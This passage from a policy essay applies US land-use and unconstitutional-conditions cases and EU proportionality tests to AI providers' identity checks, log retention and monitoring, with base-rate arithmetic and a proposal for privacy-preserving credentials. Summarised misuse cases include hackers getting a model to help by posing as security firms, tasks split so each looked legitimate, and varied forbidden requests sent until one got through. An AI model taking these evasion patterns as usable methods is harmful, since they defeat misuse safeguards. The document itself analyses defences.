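Most of these verdicts depend on the user being able to go elsewhere. If every leading provider required a passport and a selfie for its best general model, the programmer could no longer avoid the check by changing subscriptions, and a refugee whom one provider rejected would probably be rejected by the others too. Sullivan argued that a government's leverage grows as it displaces the private alternatives to a benefit. A handful of companies with identical rules would gain leverage in the same way, even if none had a monopoly.

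It would matter how the companies came to have the same rule. If each had concluded separately that anonymous use of a certain capability was too dangerous, the rule would still not be coercive under Berman's test, because a good reason remains good when several companies share it. If they had agreed on the rule so that none would lose customers by imposing it, they would be acting much like Epstein's monopolist. The prediction baseline would then count against them, because without the agreement, competition would have kept at least one of them from imposing the rule.

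Open-weight models would then be the main alternative for anyone who couldn't or wouldn't comply. A lag of a few months behind frontier models is tolerable for most work, including hobbyists' projects and probably much programming. If the lag grew to several years, or if governments restricted open-weight models, people who refused a provider's conditions would lose far more than they do now. A provider that demanded passports while campaigning to ban open-weight models would fit Zimmerman's description of a coercive offer, because it would be helping to remove an option its users might have preferred.

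## Are identity checks and monitoring connected to the risk that justifies them?

A provider can have a good reason to keep strangers from using a dangerous capability and still demand something unrelated to that reason in exchange for access. The germaneness test, whose leading case concerns a beach house, is used to identify such demands.

### The view from the road

James and Marilyn Nollan rented a beachfront bungalow in Ventura County, California. They could buy the lot if they demolished the bungalow, and they wanted to replace it with a three-bedroom house. The California Coastal Commission offered them a permit on condition that they let the public walk along their beach, between the sea wall and the high-tide line. There were public beaches a quarter of a mile to the north and 1,800 feet to the south, so the path would have been useful.

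In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission argued that a bigger house would block the view of the sea, discourage passing drivers from using the beach by creating a "psychological barrier", and add to crowding. Justice Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, assumed these reasons were good enough to refuse the permit. He also accepted that the commission could have imposed a condition that served the same purpose, such as a height limit or even a spot on the Nollans' land for passers-by to view the sea. But the commission had required a path for people already on the beach, which did nothing for a driver who couldn't see the beach. Scalia thought the commission was playing on two meanings of "access", seeing the beach and walking along it.

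Scalia compared the permit to a law that bans shouting fire in a crowded theatre but exempts anyone who pays the state $100. The exemption leaves people freer than a total ban would, but it suggests that the state cares more about the money than about safety. In a footnote, he added that officials who can trade exemptions this way have a reason to write stricter rules than they need, so that they have something to waive. An AI provider could similarly set its filters to refuse too many security questions, then relax them for people who verify their identity. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Daybreak Blue, whose main benefit is fewer refusals, but an outsider would find it hard to tell.

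The commission had been fairly open about its wider aim of creating a continuous public beach, and had attached the same condition to 43 of 60 permits along that stretch of coast. The Court replied that California could pursue this plan if it paid for it. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought a rational connection was enough. He found one because drivers who saw people walking on the sand would realise that the beach was public. Scalia answered that the commission itself had found that the houses would hide the beach completely.

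### Conditions that reach outside the programme

A condition can be connected to its purpose and still reach too far into a person's other activities. In 2003 Congress offered billions of dollars to private organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups objected to the second condition, partly because it would hinder their work with prostitutes on preventing infection.

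The U.S. Supreme Court struck that condition down by six votes to two in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. Nobody challenged the ban on spending, which was the first kind. He put the pledge in the second category because an organisation can't oppose prostitution when it spends federal money and be neutral when it spends its own. Roberts admitted the line is "hardly clear", since the government can always redefine a programme to include the condition.

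Most conditions on AI access are properly limited to how people use the service. For example, software may scan prompts for signs of an attack. But a rule that barred verified researchers from criticising the provider, or required them to hand over their logs from rival models, would control what they do elsewhere.

In dissent, Scalia argued that outside conduct can also undermine a programme, because a group that receives federal money for one activity can spend more of its own on another. Information from outside an account can likewise be relevant to AI misuse within it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that began OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network. But following up a tip about suspected criminals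 is very different from making every user disclose what they do on other services.

### Three steps for an AI provider

Together, the two cases suggest a three-step test. The provider should name a risk serious enough to justify refusing access, explain how the condition lowers that risk, and use the information it collects only for that purpose. Any other use is in effect a new condition and needs its own justification.

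Some published explanations are too vague to pass the first step. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* refers only to compliance, security and eligibility, which could cover almost any demand. Anthropic says identity verification helps it "prevent abuse", among other things. "Abuse" can be as vague as "access" was in *Nollan*. It could mean engineering a virus, paying with a stolen card, copying the model or logging in from the wrong country, and checking a passport helps much more against some of these than others.

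Anthropic's main argument for storing logs is that some attacks only become visible across many requests, a claim specific enough to test.

### What does a name add?

Identity checks could reduce misuse by deterring people, helping investigators identify who was responsible, keeping banned users out, or confirming that a specialist is who they claim to be. The evidence for these effects varies considerably.

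Identity checks are most likely to deter people who need thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked fairly ordinary. If each account had required a different person to show a physical document and a live face, the campaign would have been much slower and more expensive. But a hacker working for a foreign government may have little to fear from giving a name.

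Anthropic responded in February by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The increase isn't evidence that verification worked, but it doesn't prove that verification failed either, because the stricter checks covered only some routes and Anthropic may have become better at spotting such campaigns.

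Formal identification has contributed little to the attributions that providers have published. In February, Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, technical details of their requests and information from other companies. Some DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, and some Moonshot requests contained details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connected ChatGPT accounts to known hacking groups partly through a sign-up email address reportedly also used for phishing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation in which users gave themselves away by asking ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports.

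Anthropic didn't begin its identity checks until April 2026, so they couldn't have helped in the earlier cases, though they might in future. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected OpenAI to want the real names of people whose dangerous prompts got past its safeguards. But a name can also mislead. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media in the spring of 2026, in a month-long campaign run entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. An identity record would have pointed to the customers whose keys were stolen.

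The same report contains the best evidence that a provider needs a way to keep banned users out. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. One of the scientists had sought help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

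Requiring a new document and a new face each time would make this harder, though perhaps not impossible for a well-funded group. It would also identify only the operator, not the scientists using the platform. OpenAI's November rule fits that problem better because it requires review of services that let others use its models directly.

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, the company can now require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It hasn't published how many users pass or fail, or how many of those who fail had done anything wrong.

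The connection between identity checks and the risk that justifies them is strongest for specialists. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers who got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. A vetting process can check such a claim with the supposed employer, which a model can't do from the conversation alone. OpenAI bases its cybersecurity programme on the idea that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

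Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology. In two of its September cases, researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins that could lead to either painkillers or poisons. Its classifier mostly let the work through. Anthropic had intended this, because blocking the work would also have blocked useful medicine. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes.

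Those cases also show the limits of vetting. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. Proof of employment would have confirmed that they were scientists, but it would not have shown what someone else might do with their results. A customer can also hide its identity behind a respectable front company. MiniMax, one of the Chinese labs, resold American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it.

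### What do stored logs add?

The evidence for stored logs is better. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and split their attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Anthropic doesn't specify which records they used, but it's hard to see how they could have reconstructed the operation without any.

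The copying campaigns are a clearer example. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, an ordinary request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another method, in which attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through.

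Logs can also protect the customer. A company whose API key has been stolen may not notice, but a sudden change in the key's use can reveal the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as one reason for comparing activity over time.

Providers can detect some patterns without the text of conversations, though. The DeepSeek accounts also stood out because they were active at coordinated times and shared payment details. A provider that stores prompts should be able to explain what it learns from them that it couldn't learn from timing and billing records.

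The chikungunya platform, the best published example of hidden misuse, used a service with zero data retention to hide its users' requests. This supports making retention a condition of access. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers only its Covered Models, and there is good reason to start with the most capable models, since they can do the most harm. But the rule would not have applied to the earlier Claude models that the platform was using in May.

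The only misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in the September report was one copying case. Anthropic partly credits its safeguards for this, which is plausible. Employees of Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because they thought those had weaker protections. This is evidence that strong safeguards can lead attackers to switch models, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from retention and how much from the filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive.

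Anthropic has also reported banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated detection and investigations by its staff. The bans are evidence that monitoring leads to action, but the count doesn't measure how much misuse went unnoticed or how many bans depended on stored conversations. Almost all of this evidence comes from companies defending their own rules, and none has published a comparison of similar users with and without an access condition.

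### Do know-your-customer checks reduce financial crime?

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, so finance ought to provide better evidence, but most of it is discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the effect of the whole policy on criminal finances at under 0.1%, and the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Both estimates are based on money that authorities seized, so they would miss any crime that the rules deterred.

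Part of the problem is that firms don't always carry out the checks. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms worldwide that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in more than a fifth they didn't ask for any.

*Drug Money and Bank Lending* (2020), a study of Colombia by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams, is more encouraging. It found that bank deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking after the country introduced tighter controls in 2008. This suggests that criminals notice such controls and move their money, but not that they sell fewer drugs.

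These results don't apply directly to AI, partly because bank rules combine identity checks with transaction monitoring, so it's hard to know which of them works. But displacement could be more valuable in AI than in banking. A launderer can choose among thousands of banks and can also use cash, whereas only two or three companies may offer a new AI capability. If all of them vet their users, an attacker may have to wait months for an alternative. If open-weight models already offer the capability, an identity check probably does little more than move the attacker to those models.

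### Which purposes fit?

Providers give several reasons for collecting identity records and logs, and could easily add more. How well the data serves a purpose depends on both the purpose and the kind of data.

| Purpose | Identity check | Stored conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing serious misuse | Strong for specialist tools, weak for everyday questions | Strong where harm shows only across many requests |
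| Preventing fraud and account theft | Strong against mass sign-ups, partial against theft | Strong, since unusual activity stands out |
| Checking age | Strong, although a name isn't necessary | Weak, since it relies on guesswork |
| Enforcing sanctions and regional limits | Depends on whether the rule concerns nationality or location | Weak; connection records are more useful |
| Preventing copying | Strong against networks of fake accounts | Strong |
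| Marketing | None | None |
| Training new models | None | None, if the stated reason is safety |

Copying is the most debatable of these. Anthropic presents it as a safety problem because a copied model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and because its own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. The concern is real, but copying also helps Anthropic's competitors. A company is entitled to refuse customers who copy its product, so Anthropic doesn't need to justify the condition on safety grounds. If it stated the commercial purpose openly, the condition would be easier to judge, because that purpose justifies checks on bulk users but hardly on someone who asks a few questions a day.

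Passports, the documents people most often show, are poorly suited to enforcing regional limits because they prove nationality, not residence. If Anthropic wanted to know whether the subscriber in New Zealand was using Claude from Russia, a Russian passport was little help. Nationality did matter under the export order of June 2026, but the government had withdrawn that order months before this check.

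Training a misuse detector on flagged conversations serves the purpose for which the provider stored them, but training the next general model on everyone's stored conversations does not, even if they would be useful for it.

### How does a justified check acquire new purposes?

Once a company has collected information for a good reason, using it for something else takes little extra effort. Between 2013 and 2019, more than 140 million Twitter users provided phone numbers or email addresses after the company asked for them to secure accounts. Twitter also used them to target advertising. In 2022, it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty to settle the US government's claims. Nearly everyone would accept giving a phone number to keep thieves out of their account, but few would have agreed to its use for advertising if Twitter had asked separately.

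Verification processes can similarly expand without anyone misusing the data. OpenAI originally justified its organisation check as a way "to mitigate unsafe use of AI", as quoted by IT Brew. It now also requires advertisers to verify their businesses, though it doesn't ask them for identity verification as well. Checking advertisers is sensible because fraudsters buy advertisements, but this fraud has little to do with dangerous model capabilities, so the original justification doesn't cover these checks.

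Providers' promises about how they will use data are the main protection against this, so the wording matters. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are, "and not for any other purposes", but further down the same page it adds meeting its legal and safety obligations. For stored conversations on its newest models, it promised in June not to train new Claude models on them or use them for "any non-safety-related purpose", according to text copied into the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. This rules out marketing but leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as safety, which could in time include protecting its models from competitors.

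### Does a close connection make a condition fair?

Kathleen Sullivan and Cass Sunstein, two of the doctrine's best-known critics, doubted that germaneness could separate fair conditions from unfair ones. A condition can be oppressive even when it is closely related to its purpose, and harmless even when it is not. Suppose a provider made security researchers keep a webcam on, with a guard watching, whenever they used its most capable model. The guard might well catch misuse, so the condition would be germane, but few people would call it fair. Requiring new customers to say how they had heard of the company would have nothing to do with safety, but it would hardly hurt anyone.

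The *Open Society* case supports the first half of this objection. The pledge was arguably relevant, since Congress wanted to eradicate prostitution, which can spread HIV. Scalia wrote that the Court had never struck down a relevant condition unless the condition was itself unconstitutional. The majority replied that its precedents were "not so limited". Scalia also gave some support to the second half, because he doubted that even an irrelevant condition on a minor federal programme would coerce anyone.

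The test is also easy to manipulate. In *Dole*, the Court connected drinking ages to highway money by describing the purpose of the money broadly, as safe travel between states. A provider that describes its purpose as "responsible AI" can connect almost any condition to it. In *Why the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine Is an Anachronism* (1990), Sunstein proposed abandoning a single doctrine and considering, for each right, whether the government had a good enough reason for the burden it imposed.

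These are good objections to using germaneness as the only test, but it is still useful for exposing pretexts. The Coastal Commission cited views and crowding, but once the Court compared those concerns with the path, it became clear that the state mainly wanted a public beach without paying for it. The same comparison would expose a provider that demanded passports, supposedly to prevent biological attacks, and then used them to enforce regional prices. It wouldn't help with the webcam, because there the provider would be honest about its purpose but demand too much.

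## How much identification and monitoring is proportionate?

The best-known rule in American law against excessive conditions, such as the webcam requirement, comes from a dispute over a shop's expansion.

### A store beside a creek

Florence Dolan owned a plumbing and electrical supply store in Tigard, near Portland, Oregon. She wanted to nearly double its size and pave a 39-space car park. A flood-prone creek ran along the edge of her land. The city offered her a permit on condition that she hand over the part of her land in the floodplain as a public greenway, plus a 15-foot strip beside it for a foot and cycle path. Together these made up about a tenth of the property.

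In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the majority accepted that both demands were relevant, because more paving sends more water into the creek and a cycle path can take some cars off the road. Tigard therefore passed the test that the Coastal Commission had failed in *Nollan*. The remaining question was how much the city could ask for. Chief Justice Rehnquist thought some state courts had been too lax in accepting very general statements about the connection, and others too strict in requiring a city to show that its demand exactly matched a need created by that one development. He settled on "rough proportionality", which required the city to make an individual determination that its demand was related to the development's impact "both in nature and extent", though the city didn't need a precise calculation.

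Tigard hadn't done this. To limit flooding, it needed Dolan to leave the floodplain unbuilt, but it never explained why the public also needed access, which would take away her right to keep people off her land. To justify the path, the city estimated that the bigger store would generate roughly 435 extra trips a day, but it found only that a path "could offset some of the traffic demand" and didn't estimate how much. The Court held that finding the path could offset traffic was not enough.

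AI providers can easily ask for more identification than they need. To keep a banned user from returning, a provider has to know that a new account doesn't belong to the same person, but it doesn't need the name, nationality and date of birth that a passport check reveals. Providers also mostly claim that their checks could reduce risk, without showing by how much. On the Daybreak application form, OpenAI states that extra identification and its existing safeguards together "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". This may well be true, but the form gives no figure and doesn't separate the effect of identification from that of the existing safeguards.

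### Refusals, money and fee schedules

Two later cases widened the rule. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres near Orlando, Florida, and offered to leave the other 11 or so undeveloped. The water district wanted him either to shrink the project to one acre or to pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. Florida's highest court found no violation under *Dolan*, because the district had taken nothing from Koontz and one of its demands was only for money.

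In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that the test applies even when an applicant refuses a condition and is denied a permit, and that it covers demands for money. If refusals didn't count, officials could avoid the test by saying "no, unless you agree" instead of "yes, if you agree". Justice Kagan's dissent agreed about refusals but objected to covering demands for money, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*. By the same reasoning, an AI user who refuses an excessive check and loses access has as good a complaint as one who gives in. The comparison should also include money, since individual applicants to Daybreak need a paid plan and a hardware key.

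The district also argued that it had given Koontz another way to get a permit. The Court answered that one acceptable alternative would have been enough, but that permission for a smaller project was no substitute for the one he had proposed. A provider could likewise make up for an excessive passport demand by accepting, say, an employer's confirmation for the same capability. Leaving the user with the standard tier reduces the pressure to agree, which matters for coercion, but it doesn't make the condition on the advanced capability any more proportionate.

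George Sheetz had to pay $23,420 towards roads before he could put a small prefabricated house on his land in El Dorado County, California. The county took the figure from a schedule based on building type and location, without estimating the traffic from his house. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that conditions set by legislation must meet the same test as those an official imposes on one applicant. It left open whether a rule for a whole class must fit as closely as a demand aimed at one owner. Justice Gorsuch thought it must, because government "rarely mitigates a constitutional problem by multiplying it". Justice Kavanaugh, writing for three justices, stressed that the Court had not ruled against reasonable formulas.

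Sheetz lost again when the case went back to the state courts. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2025), the California Court of Appeal agreed with Gorsuch that the test was the same, but held that a county could pass it with a fee proportionate to the overall impact of the type of building being built. Brian Hodges, one of Sheetz's lawyers, objects that the court examined the county's method instead of the fee's effect on Sheetz, who had to help pay for traffic caused by commercial development. His *Sheetz after Sheetz* (2026) reports that California's highest court has since stripped the ruling of its value as precedent and that the US Supreme Court declined to take the case a second time, which leaves the question about classes open.

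Ordinary AI users could make Sheetz's complaint. If someone has to show a passport to ask about her tax return because a stranger might use the same model to attack a hospital, she bears the burden of a risk she doesn't create.

### Why a permit is a poor model for an account

Rough proportionality would need changes to work for AI. Tigard had to consider only one store, whereas a provider has millions of accounts and can't decide which users are safe enough to skip a check without first learning a good deal about them. An individual determination, which protected Dolan, could therefore leave AI users with less privacy than a general rule would.

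A planner can also estimate the extra traffic that a bigger shop will almost certainly bring, whereas nearly all AI accounts cause no serious harm and a very few might cause a great deal. The typical user therefore has no serious harm to offset.

Compensation doesn't carry over well to identity checks either. The constitutional rule was about paying for property, so the city of Tigard could still have had its path by buying the land at a fair price. But paying someone whose face scan has leaked doesn't make the scan private again.

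El Dorado County's method of setting its fee is more useful here than the fee itself. The county sorted buildings into classes, estimated how much each class affected the roads, and charged accordingly. A provider could do the same with capabilities, requiring little identification or monitoring of people who want help with a letter and much more of people who want working exploits.

### Suitability, necessity and balance

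European courts have long judged general rules by their proportionality, using a test that grew out of German administrative law. They first ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim. They then check, in order, that the measure helps to achieve the aim (suitability), that no milder measure would achieve it equally well (necessity), and that the burden on people is not excessive for the benefit, even if nothing milder would work (balance, or proportionality in the strict sense).

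*Dolan* has no separate step for alternatives, though the Court came close to one when it asked why a private greenway would not be enough. These American cases also have no clear equivalent of the balance step, which is the step that would rule out the webcam even if it caught more misuse than any other measure.

The closest European case to AI data retention is probably *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice found the directive suitable for its purpose because such records could help investigators, but annulled it because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive applied to practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to serious crime, and set few limits on access to the records.

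The same court was more permissive in 2024, in a case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net. It allowed a French agency to match internet addresses with subscribers' names to enforce copyright, on conditions that included strict separation of identity data from other records. An AI provider could similarly keep identity records separate from conversations and require a documented reason before anyone links them. Anthropic partly does this by using Persona to hold ID scans, although Anthropic staff can view them.

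A weakness of the necessity step is that a milder measure rarely works exactly as well as a strict one. Anyone defending the strict measure can usually point to some small advantage, and the court then has to decide whether that advantage justifies the extra burden.

### Comparing a strict measure with a milder one

A little algebra makes this choice clearer. Let H be the harm that a provider expects from a capability over a year if it imposes no access condition. A strict measure, such as a passport check, cuts that harm by the fraction r1 and imposes a burden B1 on users. A milder one, such as a limit on the number of requests, cuts it by r2 at burden B2. Under either measure, the total cost is the remaining harm plus the burden, so the strict measure is better only if

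(1 − r1)H + B1 < (1 − r2)H + B2

which simplifies to

(r1 − r2)H > B1 − B2

A stricter measure is justified only if the extra harm it prevents exceeds the extra burden it imposes. Suppose the harm, H, is 1,000 in some common unit. The strict measure prevents 70% of it at a burden of 200, and the milder one prevents 60% at a burden of 50. The strict measure is much better than doing nothing, because it prevents 700 units of harm at a burden of 200. But it prevents only 100 more units than the milder measure and adds 150 units of burden, so it isn't worth choosing over the milder one.

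If the capability were more dangerous and H were 3,000, the strict measure would prevent another 300 in harm for the same extra burden of 150 and would be justified. The break-even value of H is the extra burden divided by the difference in effectiveness, here 150 ÷ 0.1, or 1,500. A provider that can't estimate H exactly may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 1,500.

Providers know H least well, because serious misuse is rare and has no long record, and a frightening enough scenario can make the estimate almost arbitrarily large. Even a huge H does not by itself justify the strict measure, since the difference between r1 and r2 may be close to zero if attackers can use stolen documents or switch to an open-weight model. A huge H also means that a lot of harm remains after the strict measure, which may be a reason not to offer the capability at all.

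The values of r1 and r2 are nearly as uncertain. To estimate them, a provider could introduce a check for a random half of new accounts and look equally hard for misuse in both halves. But attackers might move to the unchecked half, which would make the check look more effective than it was.

Some parts of the burden can be measured, such as how long a check takes, how many genuine users it rejects and how many people give up. The questions people stop asking are much harder to count. A total also doesn't show who bears the burden, since a check that takes most people two minutes may exclude a refugee completely. The formula can therefore show that a strict measure is excessive, but a measure that passes may still be unfair to the people it affects worst.

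### Who should have to prove it?

Because so much is unknown, the burden of proof will often decide the result, as it did in *Speiser*. In a footnote, *Dolan* put the burden on the city because the city had made a decision about one applicant's land, and left it on the challenger for most general zoning rules. Applying this distinction mechanically would favour AI providers, because their conditions are mostly general. But courts defer to zoning rules partly because elected bodies make them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are not elected bodies.

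The California court's approach in Sheetz's case suits AI better. JD Supra's *Sheetz and Takings Law Revisited* explains that the county had to show that its fee was roughly proportionate before Sheetz had to show that it was invalid. An AI provider should likewise have to justify its condition first, because it chose the condition and holds the misuse records. For each class of capability, it should state the risk, how much the condition is likely to reduce it and which milder measures it rejected. Critics could then more easily supply evidence that the provider can't see, for example about people who have no accepted document or have stopped using the service for sensitive questions.

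Providers who worry that detailed detection rates would help attackers should still publish ranges or show the details to an independent auditor. When a new model comes out and no evidence exists yet, it seems fair to let providers act on a forecast, as long as they set a date to check whether it was right.

California imposes such a duty on its counties, which must show every five years that they still need their unspent development fees. A court found that El Dorado County had failed to do so for several funds, and Hodges reports that the county later agreed to refund about $9.5 million. A five-year interval would be far too long for AI, because a capability that is exceptional today may be free to download within months.

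### One million accounts, a hundred attackers

The burden of monitoring includes the innocent people it flags, who can far outnumber the malicious users it catches. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitoring detects 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. It would correctly flag 90 accounts and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one in twelve flagged accounts would be malicious.

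The table compares this with monitoring only the 10,000 accounts that use a particular capability. In the second row, attackers are as rare among those accounts as elsewhere. In the third, half of all attackers have sought out the capability.

| Accounts monitored | Malicious accounts among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
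| 10,000, same share of attackers | 1 | 0.9 on average | About 10 | 8% |
| 10,000, half of all attackers | 50 | 45 | About 10 | 82% |

If the share of attackers stays the same, narrower monitoring leaves 990,000 people unmonitored and spares about 990 a false accusation, but its flags are no more reliable. It also misses the 99 attackers outside the group, so it is a good choice only if they can't do much harm without the restricted capability. The third row is probably more realistic for a capability like exploit writing, because attackers have a reason to seek it out. In that case, narrower monitoring is both less intrusive and far more accurate.

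These error rates are per account. A provider that quoted a rate per message would report a much lower number. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 600 messages in a month has about a 45% chance of at least one false flag.

An 8% chance that a flagged account is malicious may justify a closer look, but not a suspension. Suppose human reviewers read the conversations behind all 1,090 or so flags, confirm 90% of the attackers and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent users. The provider would then ban 81 attackers and about 50 innocent people. Review would help a great deal, but more than a third of the bans would still be mistakes, which is a strong argument for explaining bans and allowing appeals.

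### Asking for less

The most obvious way to reduce the burden is to check only people who want dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does roughly this with Daybreak. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Covered Models applies the same idea more coarsely. The list currently includes Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, so the rule also covers people with harmless uses, such as planning a holiday. Fable 5 is also still on the list, two versions later. Developers should remove models from a capability-based tier as well as add them, because checks and monitoring do less good once people can get the same capability elsewhere without them.

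A provider could instead wait for signs of misuse before asking for identification. In the example above, it would ask roughly 1,090 users for a passport instead of a million. But the check would come only after the suspicious activity, which may be too late for a single catastrophic request. It also does little against an operation spread across so many accounts that none looks unusual. The fairness of the check depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a foreign name or a shared internet connection, the same innocent people will be checked repeatedly.

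A provider can also rely on an organisation that already knows the user. A hospital or university could confirm that a researcher works there and has a reason to use a restricted model, without sending a copy of her passport. The organisation could withhold her name unless the provider found evidence of misuse. If it risked losing access for all its staff, it would have a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for. This arrangement works well for large employers but badly for independent researchers, and a front company can vouch for its own people. An employer may also learn more about how the researcher uses AI than she would like.

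Deleting records sooner reduces the damage if they are exposed. If a service receives roughly the same amount of text every day, the amount it holds is proportional to how long it keeps it. A theft or court order could therefore expose about 60 times as much material under a five-year policy as under a 30-day one. But early deletion also removes records that investigators need to detect slow campaigns, so the period should depend on how long it takes to detect the misuse in question. Who holds the records also matters, so some organisations would prefer to keep their monitoring data themselves. After checking an identity document, a provider could often keep only the result and delete the scan within days.

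### Credentials that leave out the name

Cryptography lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing others. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed using it to show websites that a user is a real person. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which introduced government ID checks for organisations eight months later. Their proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or link what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

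In one common design, a woman visits an issuer, such as a tax office, which checks that she is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it. When she opens an account with an AI provider, her phone combines the secret with the provider's name to produce a pseudonym, a long string of characters. The phone sends the provider this pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a secret signed by the issuer, without revealing anything else.

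A user's secret always produces the same pseudonym for a given provider. If the provider bans her, she can't come back with that credential, even though the provider never learns her name. Another provider would see a different pseudonym and couldn't tell that she has an account with both.

This would help keep out banned users and prevent mass sign-ups, two of the main purposes of identity checks. If Anthropic had allowed one account per credential, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it blamed on Chinese labs would have needed credentials from about 24,000 people. Attackers could still buy or rent credentials, and sellers have less to fear when their names aren't attached. With several issuers, one person may also be able to get a credential from each. But selfie checks are vulnerable too, and Adler and colleagues urged standards bodies to reconsider how far to trust them now that AI can fake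 a face.

A related kind of credential proves a single attribute, such as being over 18, living in a supported country or working for an approved security firm. Such a proof can nearly identify someone if few people share the attribute, for example if it shows that they are one of a firm's three security researchers.

Deployments so far have mostly been for checking age. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its Wallet app, and the European Commission published a design for an age-checking app that five member states agreed to pilot. Either could let a chatbot confirm that a user is an adult without seeing a birth date, but an age proof alone doesn't stop one adult from opening many accounts. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, comes closer to a personhood credential because it scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. Even if a credential reveals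 very little when people use it, signing up can require a lot of personal data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting iris data in Spain.

This privacy makes it harder to trace misuse to a person. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the provider can give the police a pseudonym, but the issuer can't connect it to a person even under a court order. Investigators would have to rely on payment records, internet addresses and the conversations themselves. The same evidence limits the user's privacy, since a credential doesn't hide the name on her bank card or the details she types into a prompt.

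Designers can restore attribution by letting a trusted third party reveal the name behind a pseudonym when a court orders it. But the user then has to trust that party not to abuse the power or lose control of it, and the system no longer meets the requirement that nobody can trace her. For ordinary chatbot use, an untraceable credential is probably the better choice, because names have contributed little to the attributions providers have published. For a model that writes working exploits, the expected harm is much larger, so a provider could reasonably ask for a name that investigators can recover.

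## What happened when Anthropic required 30-day retention?

Anthropic's rule on storing conversations is the clearest case so far of a provider imposing a condition of access, facing objections, and then offering some customers a milder condition. This took twelve weeks.

### The rule of 9 June

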